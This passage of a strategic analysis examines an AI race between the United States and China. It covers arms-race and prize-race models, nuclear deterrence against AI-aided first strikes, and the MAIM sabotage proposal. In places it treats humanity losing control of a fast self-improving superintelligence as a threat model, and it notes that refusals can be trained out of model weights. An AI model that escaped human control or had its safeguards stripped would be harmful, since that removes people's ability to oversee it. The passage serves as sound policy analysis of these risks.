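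Haste can also slow adoption. Suppose an army can field a system three months earlier by skipping tests, but a serious failure would force it to withdraw the system for a year. If the tests would have prevented that failure, skipping them saves time on average only if the chance of failure is below 3/12, or 25 per cent. This calculation counts only lost time, not the people a failure might kill. An army that expects to fight within three months might accept a much higher risk, because a fully tested system might arrive only after the war.

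## How rivals respond to each other's numbers and speed

How much haste an army will risk depends partly on what it thinks its rival is doing. The best-known model of such reactions comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War. In his model, the forces of two states, x and y, change as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

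The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's forces, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own forces holds each state back. The numbers g and h represent old grievances or ambitions, which add to each state's buildup even if its rival has no weapons.

If k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 10 on both sides, each state stops building when its forces equal half its rival's plus 10, which happens when both have 20. To see whether a build-up settles in general, suppose one state adds a drone for reasons of its own. Its rival eventually adds l/b drones in response, the first state adds (k/a) × (l/b) more, and so on. If ab is greater than kl, these additions shrink and the build-up settles. If kl is greater, each round is larger than the last.

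| k on both sides (a = 1, g = 10) | Where each side's forces settle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1.2 | Never (from 20, they pass 450 within ten years) |

In the model, a state may also gain little by building more. If one side's g rises from 10 to 13 while k stays at 0.5, that side goes from 20 units to 24, but its rival ends up with 22, so the four extra units give a lead of only two.

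Richardson tested his idea on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. Their combined spending grew faster as it got larger, much as the equations predict. But five years of budgets give only four yearly increases, too few to rule out other explanations. Some early statistical studies of arms races also used crude methods and reached doubtful conclusions.

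The equations also don't specify what x and y measure. The economist Ron Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that this let researchers apply them to many situations, but researchers had to choose an interpretation before they could test them. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Lewis F Richardson* cites Smith for some evidence that such models fit the military spending of India and Pakistan.

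The choice of measure would matter a lot for AI. In Richardson's equations, China would respond to American chips by adding more of its own, but Huawei can't make enough of them, whatever China's leaders want. China might build drones instead, and a test that counted only chips would miss that response.

Rivals can match a change in speed much sooner than a change in numbers. If a state builds 100,000 extra drones, its rival needs factories and months of production to catch up. If the state cuts human review of each target from ten minutes to two, its rival can issue the same order that day. Such an order costs almost nothing, so expense does little to limit a race in speed. The main restraint is commanders' fear of errors, which may weaken if they expect the enemy to act first.

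### Races in quantity and races in quality

In *Arms Races* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in quantity, where states build more of the same weapons, from races in quality, where they try to replace existing weapons with better ones. He thought races in quantity were more likely to end in war because they require more money and people every year, until one side gives up or decides to fight before it falls behind. A race in quality need not take an ever larger share of national income. He also expected it to lead to rough parity, because each side would soon match the other's inventions.

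Huntington suggested that a race in quality "may well be a most desirable form of competition" between the United States and the Soviet Union, at least compared with limited wars. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987 and expected many of its members to question this claim.

Arms races usually mix quantity and quality. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes the race before 1914 as obviously quantitative but also qualitative in less visible ways. Data on American and Soviet weapons gave Huntington's theory qualified support, but showed a more complicated race than he had described. Better weapons can also make war more tempting if they let a state destroy its rival's forces before the rival can use them.

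Huntington's distinction between races in quality and races in quantity fits AI badly, because developers generally need more chips to train better models. A race in quality therefore also becomes a race in quantity, with the growing burden that worried him. His expectation of parity has held up better so far, because copying has helped keep the American lead to months. Parity would end if AI began to improve itself fast enough for the leader to pull away.

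### Guessing what the rival has

Outsiders can roughly count a rival's chips and drones, but they mostly can't tell how good its secret models are, how fast its agents run, or how long its commanders take to approve a strike. A state may even misjudge its own strength. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

In Richardson's equations, overestimating a rival's weapons can make a build-up larger or even endless. A state that believes its rival has m times as many weapons as it really has will react as though k were m times as large. With k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 10, the two sides settle at 20 if they count correctly but at 50 if both overestimate by 60 per cent. With the same values, the build-up never settles if both overestimate by more than a factor of two. During the missile gap, American projections were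 too high by a factor of at least five.

Underestimates would slow the race. If each side saw only half of the other's weapons, they would settle at about 13. But governments have a reason to overestimate, because underestimating an enemy can lose a war, while overestimating it mostly wastes money. Suppose a rival has 20 weapons and intelligence agencies report that it has between 10 and 40. If planners prepare for 40 to be safe, they react to twice the real number without anyone having made a mistake.

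### Races for a prize

In Richardson's model, a race has no winner. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman instead modelled a race for a single prize in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

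Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − d, which gives it a payoff of roughly s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no greater than d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent.

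Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams are complete enemies, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the risk averages 67 per cent. The risk also averages 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, so all the extra risk here comes from teams learning their own capability.

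The later model in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) gives a more hopeful result. Teams that discover they are close together may race dangerously, but a team that discovers it is far ahead can be careful. In the example with complete enemies, the risk is 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1 and 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8. A race can therefore be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. In the model, races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

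Openness should calm a race in numbers if it corrects overestimates, but it could make a race for a prize worse if two states learned from it that they were almost level.

### When racing stops being the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is not in a state's own interest. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then change one number at a time. The table shows the payoffs for one of two identical states.

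| Assumption | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the supporters' view, racing is the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

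Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste leaves less time for safety. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. But racing is still dominant, because 1 is better than the 0 a side gets if it doesn't race and its rival does.

They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, since the winner might not have advanced enough AI to dominate its rival. They say racing is then no longer dominant. But a state still can't do worse by racing, since it does equally well against a rival that holds back and better against one that races.

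A state gets a positive reason to hold back only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. It then does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

The increase from 3 to 5 is therefore the most important change, and probably the easiest to dispute. It represents the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. Someone who doubts that the United States and China could cooperate would keep the payoff at 3. Accepting the increase doesn't require believing that winning is worth less, because 5 is higher than even the original 4.

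Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters. Still, the final numbers show how much trust a state might need. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects a payoff of 5p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better if p is above one third.

They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race. They think no government can be certain of this, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

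### Racing despite the danger

Others think states will race even if they expect a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rivals deploy a dangerous technology early although its expected value is negative. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in this region. Both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first, because the loser would miss the prize and still suffer any catastrophe.

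A simplified calculation shows why making the catastrophe worse might not deter anyone. Suppose the AI causes a disaster with probability q, whichever state deploys it, and the disaster costs each state D. Otherwise, winning is worth W and losing costs L. The two choices are then worth:

deploying first: (1 − q)W − qD

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − q)L − qD

Since qD appears in both lines, it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better by (1 − q)(W + L), however large D is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that warning shots, such as smaller accidents, would not stop a race by themselves. It also finds that a greater risk widens the gap between the point at which rivals deploy and the point that would be best for everyone.

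But the disaster cancels out only if the rival would deploy the AI anyway. If neither state deployed it, both would avoid the risk. The disagreement with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is therefore largely about how a rival would respond to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that voluntary promises would not be enough. It proposes changing the payoffs so that each state bears more of the losses from a disaster and the winner gets less of the prize.

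Restraint is also harder with more competitors, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of deploying a dangerous system by mistake, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 52 per cent. However, few of these programmes are likely to have enough chips to build such a system, so the number of serious competitors is much smaller.

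### Whether racing defeats itself

The case for racing to build superintelligence depends on the premises that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if both premises are true, racing is self-defeating.

If China believed that an American superintelligence would make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project or steal from it. Poor security would let China keep up by stealing the results, while perfect security would leave it with force as its only way to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman see three ways around this problem, but think that none of them works:

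- China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The United States might keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to be careful.

If the premises hold, the winner would also be more likely to lose control of its AI. To overpower every other military and AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country. An American victory could therefore end American democracy, which the project was meant to protect.

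Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational state might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, racing looks like the smaller risk.

This comparison leaves out the other two dangers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a racing United States also has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding war and a 95 per cent chance of keeping its democracy. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 73 per cent. Racing then carries a 27 per cent risk of failure, higher than the 20 per cent risk of holding back.

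Katzke and Futerman also describe the choice as a trust dilemma, but their payoffs favour restraint more strongly. Mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that states could cooperate even with imperfect checks on each other.

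Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's October 2026 paper describes a similar "triple risk": a rival could overtake the state that started the race, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They are less sure that China or the United States would attack to stop the other's project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they might risk war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

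The self-defeat argument depends heavily on this risk of war. If the chance of avoiding war in the example were 98 per cent instead of 85, racing would fail only 16 per cent of the time and would again look better than holding back. On the other hand, leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously enough to attack a rival over it may also underestimate the risk of losing control of their own.

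Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to gain a comfortable lead and use part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack while the United States was pulling ahead, and that the American government would then consider safety important enough to slow down for.

### Convincing a rival that a leader will hold back

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to control AI, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons.

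*Demonstrating Restraint* considers a more difficult promise, in which the United States would develop overwhelmingly powerful AI but never use it to threaten another state's survival. An aggressive government would make the same promise. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 5 to any American government, and dominating the world is worth another 50 to an aggressive one. A peaceful government would spend up to 5 to prove its intentions. An aggressive one stands to gain 55, so it would match that spending, which therefore cannot prove that a government is peaceful.

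The United States could instead put assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke its promise. In the example, the assets would have to be worth more than 50 to deter an aggressive government. But powerful AI might make the country so rich that it no longer cared about losing them, and later leaders might be more aggressive than those who made the promise. Public promises have similar problems, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited.

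Another option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave. Ideally, the models would then refuse to help with attacks that threaten another state's survival. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply train the refusals away. China would also have to believe that the United States had no secret model without these limits.

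None of these measures would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it. Real governments are less certain, so weaker assurances might be enough. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that such power is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. The combined risk is 10 per cent. If several measures together reduced the last probability to 25 per cent, the combined risk would fall to 5 per cent. A Chinese government willing to start a preventive war at a risk of 8 per cent would hold back, even though it didn't fully trust the promise.

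## Nuclear retaliation against a state with more and faster AI

China would have less need to trust an American promise if it could still destroy American cities after any attack. An American lead in AI would be far more dangerous if it could take that ability away.

### When extra weapons stop mattering

Owning nuclear weapons doesn't guarantee a secure second strike. In the late 1950s, one American commentator claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving a Soviet attack at about one in a million, even if all ten had strong shelters at separate bases.

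Wohlstetter listed six things a retaliatory force must do. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. AI could help an attacker at three of these points, by finding weapons before launch, blocking the order to fire, and shooting down missiles.

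Suppose a state has 300 warheads, each with an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the five wartime obstacles. Each warhead then has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of getting past all five, so about 98 would get through on average. If a rival's AI cut the chance to 20 per cent at the three obstacles where it could help, the average would fall to 1.5. But the order to fire might reach either the whole force or none of it. In that case, an average of 1.5 would mean a four in five chance of no retaliation and a one in five chance of about eight explosions.

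The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, why large forces can be safer than small ones. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one. To leave only 100 on average, the attacker has to fire one missile at each of the state's missiles if it has 200, two at each if it has 400, and three at each if it has 800. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with more accurate missiles.

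| Defender's missiles | Attacking missiles needed at 50 per cent | Attacking missiles needed at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 111 |
| 400 | 800 | 333 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 778 |

If a missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target, two states with 800 missiles each are safer from surprise attack than two states with 200 each. Much of this safety disappears if the chance rises to 90 per cent. The same reasoning applies to hidden weapons, with the chance of finding a weapon replacing the chance of hitting it.

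Accuracy has improved by more than this. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and now has about a 90 per cent chance. Two warheads fired at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985, but would leave two today. The improvement came from better guidance and navigation, not AI. A state that can't rely on hardened silos has to hide its weapons or launch them before the enemy's warheads land.

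Once a state has enough nuclear weapons that are sure to survive an attack, extra ones add little. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea can outbid the United States when the survival of the North Korean government is at stake, because North Korea cares more about the outcome.

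Some strategists never accepted that superiority loses its value. *Strategy, Arms Control, & Systems Deployment* describes a Cold War strategy that relied on the United States having several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union. The United States would attack Soviet forces first, spare the cities, and hold back a secure reserve to bargain with. In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen also criticised the theory that a minimal retaliatory force was enough. But *Thinking About America's Defense* recounts a study by the air force general Glenn Kent, which found that any measure to limit damage would cost the United States more than the Soviet Union would spend to overwhelm it with a larger attack. The United States then gave more weight to protecting its own ability to strike second.

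Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this dispute with 80,000 Hours in 2025. Supporters of damage limitation think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a president who expected to lose only two could make more credible threats. The 1962 Cuban missile crisis fits their view, because the Soviet Union gave way when it had far fewer warheads. But the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and it promised not to invade. If AI left a rival with five of its 300 weapons, supporters would see a large advantage and critics would see almost none.

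### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. An attacker could use AI to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes, then send underwater drones to follow any submarine it found.

AI can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up, though. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, also points out that a detector that misses fewer submarines raises more false alarms. Suppose an attacker searches ten million square kilometres for ten submarines, one square kilometre at a time. Its detector spots 90 per cent of submarines and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand empty squares. It would report nine submarines and 10,000 false alarms. To reduce the false alarms to ten, it would need a false-alarm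 rate of one in a million. Extra agents could sort through the alarms faster, but they would often need more sensor data to tell which were real.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

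Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that AI could make the sensors needed to find submarines cheap by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for wakes, and laser satellites could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* warns that hiding submarines may become impossible. A Hoover Institution paper says upheaval is possible in the late 2030s and 2040s. These forecasts depend on large numbers of sensors that nobody has yet built, so a better AI model alone would not be enough to find the submarines.

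China has more reason than the United States to worry that AI will help an enemy find its missile submarines. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, whereas Chinese and Russian ones stay closer to home because they are easier to detect. Lieber and Press note that the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no valid technical reason to think American submarines are vulnerable. By Stefanick's count, the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but 50 in 2022, so it could follow fewer missile submarines even if AI helped find them.

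### Why an attacker needs near certainty

If an attacker finds and destroys each submarine with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it destroys all n submarines is pⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | None of five survives | None of ten survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 90 per cent |
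| 99.9 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 99 per cent |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would probably fail to destroy at least one. Winter-Levy says a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one survivor could devastate a country.

But the outcomes might be linked. Suppose the attacker relies on one method, such as reading the messages that tell submarines where to go, which has a 90 per cent chance of revealing every boat and otherwise reveals none. The chance that no submarine survives is then 90 per cent whether there are five or ten, so building more doesn't reduce it. But there is also a 10 per cent chance that all ten survive, compared with one in ten billion if the outcomes were independent.

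The attacker also has to eliminate mobile launchers, silos and bombers on the same day. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of eliminating each of these and the submarines, it has a 66 per cent chance of eliminating all four. If the attacker gains 1 from success and loses 100 from retaliation, attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is above 99 per cent. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes optimists who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well for this reason.

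No state can test such an attack beforehand. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president would also have to be willing to act on that knowledge, which American leaders were not during their atomic monopoly.

### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are trucks that carry nuclear missiles between hiding places. AI may threaten them sooner than it threatens submarines, because American satellites, aircraft and listening stations probably already collect more data on them than analysts can read. Many AI agents could search this data at once, and faster processing would leave a launcher less time to move.

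Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. If analysts take 30 minutes to find the launcher in an image and the missile takes another 30 to arrive, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where it was photographed. The attacker would need at least 400 warheads to cover that area. If AI made the analysis instantaneous, the number would fall to 100. If the missile also arrived in ten minutes instead of 30, it would fall to 11. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so the true numbers would be smaller. The attacker would still need both the analysis and the missile to be fast.

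In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors have improved greatly since then. Lalwani points out that launchers can still move at night or under cloud, but this doesn't hide them from the radar satellites Pimpale describes. A commander could instead pick a launcher's next hiding place by rolling dice. Fearon notes that no AI could predict such a choice, so the attacker would have to see the launcher move.

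### Missile defence

Missile defence would have to stop any warheads that survived the first strike. It would have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit them as they travelled at about 20 times the speed of sound, often among decoys. If ten warheads survived and the defence had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping them all would again be 35 per cent.

AI could help missile defenses tell warheads from decoys, and faster processing would leave more time to intercept the warheads. But a rival can disguise its missile tests so that the AI learns from misleading data. The defender also needs enormous numbers of interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

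Pimpale expects AI to change this by making interceptors cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can always afford to build more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much aerospace work happens on computers.

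The company accounts Pimpale cites don't by themselves support such a large reduction. Two American rocket companies spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on producing goods and launching rockets, and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove most of the production cost. Pimpale thinks it could remove some of it, since production includes engineers' work and components that are expensive mainly because of testing. But reducing the cost of his interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would require a factor of 100.

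A state facing good missile defences could also bypass them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. A desperate government might smuggle bombs into an enemy's cities. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

### Attacks on command systems

A cyber attack on a rival's nuclear command system depends mainly on having a better AI model and needs no new satellites or interceptors, so a state could try one soon after gaining a lead. Winter-Levy thinks AI is more likely to threaten command systems through hacking than by helping to find mobile or airborne command posts, though he stresses how uncertain this is.

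American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An attacker might disable some of them to delay the order to retaliate while searching for submarines and launchers. Fearon thinks the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He recommends isolating nuclear systems more rigorously from other networks. That would help, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reached machines that weren't connected to the internet.

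The attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and if it were discovered, that could start the war it was trying to win. It also couldn't safely test its software on the real systems. Faster agents could find flaws sooner, but they would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete information.

Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry letters to their commanders in which the prime minister may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. An attacker could therefore cut every link to the capital and still face retaliation.

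### Countermeasures and the time they take

A threatened state can use AI too. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect that the technologies that help track nuclear forces will also offer new ways to deceive an enemy and to communicate after an attack. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND's Edward Geist thinks AI may help deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine".

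Many countermeasures are simple, but some make accidents more likely. The times below are rough estimates.

| Countermeasure | Main cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Letting lower-ranking commanders launch | Mistaken or unauthorised launches | Days to weeks |
| Moving launchers faster and more often | Road accidents with nuclear weapons | Days to weeks |
| Netting over roads and simple decoys | Fairly cheap, but better AI may see through them | Weeks to months |
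| More launchers and silos | Money, and a rival that builds more in reply | Several years |
| Quieter submarines | Very large sums, skilled shipbuilders | Ten years or more |

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and builds 900 decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart has to destroy 1,000 targets. If its AI recognises 90 per cent of the decoys, only 190 targets remain. But if the AI also mistakes 2 per cent of the real launchers for decoys, two launchers survive with their missiles.

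Building more bases may be a poor use of money. Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that an extra base could cost its owner far more than the extra weapon that would destroy it. Pimpale fears the same problem if AI makes weapons cheaper only for the state that leads in AI.

Most of the expensive countermeasures take longer to put in place than the present American lead in AI, which is about six and a half months. The US Navy has treated its next class of missile submarine as its top priority since 2013 and was still building the first one in 2026. But an attacker that needs thousands of satellites or interceptors also takes years to build them, and its rival can watch. If the system takes five years to build and the rival notices after one year and responds within three, the response is ready before the system is, so the attacker never gets an opportunity.

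The greater danger comes from software that finds launchers in data the leader already has. Winter-Levy notes that a rival might not know its launchers had been found. If the rival discovers the weakness only when its own AI can find launchers this way, and then needs three months to set up decoys and netting, a six-month AI lead would leave it exposed for nine months and an 18-month lead for 21 months. A longer lead therefore matters most where the leader needs no new hardware, although the leader would still have to deal with the rival's submarines.

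Fear of such a gap could lead a state to take greater risks with its own weapons. Horowitz (2026) expects that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will be less likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. Protecting China's retaliatory forces might therefore make the United States safer as well.

### Whether AGI would change the nuclear balance

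Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about where the danger lies. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence possible, because thousands of steps would have to work without a realistic test and a rival has many ways to respond. He doesn't rule out an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders, but thinks nuclear deterrence would not be the worst problem then. He worries more about AGI helping terrorists make biological weapons.

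Karl Mueller's paper in the same volume distinguishes what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might launch the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman warn about. Miles Brundage shares this fear.

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do. She therefore thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer, while Brundage thinks speed encourages developers to neglect safety. The time needed for countermeasures supports Brundage's view, because faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty but not the time China needs to build a quieter submarine.

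## Attacking or capping a rival's computing power

A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent could try to stop its rival's AI project instead of waiting years for quieter submarines. AI projects depend on chips, buildings and electricity, and an enemy can attack all three. Two rivals could also agree to limit how much computing power each has.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It rests on four premises:

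1. States find a rival's bid for dominance through AI intolerable.
2. They can detect such a bid in time.
3. They can sabotage it.
4. Each state knows that its rivals could do the same to its own projects.

If all four hold, a state has little reason to make the bid. Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to firing missiles at data centres.

The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which both superpowers had a secure second strike.

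| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the attack | A nuclear strike | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When the attack comes | After the strike | Before the bid succeeds |
| What the attack does | Punishes the whole country | Stops or delays one project |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its cities | Its data centres |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because a state may give up a project it expects someone to wreck.

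When the prize is large, a threat to sabotage a project, without further punishment, deters a state only if the sabotage is very likely to succeed. If a project costs c, would be worth V, and has a probability s of falling to sabotage, its expected value is (1 − s)V − c, so the threat deters only if s is greater than 1 − c/V. For a project worth ten times its cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a similar objection. They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try.

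Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose less alarming methods of research.

### Whether states would find a rival's lead intolerable

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to come from "recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. Recursion could turn a short lead into a large one, and the leader could then invent weapons faster than anyone could respond.

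Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that superintelligence would necessarily bring such dominance, because the gap between the United States and China may stay small, China could steal the leading model, and nuclear forces may survive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that the size of the gap matters more than who is first.

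Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would be worth going to war over. He says Chinese experts also seem to see the competition as gradual, and to think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality.

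### Detecting a bid for dominance

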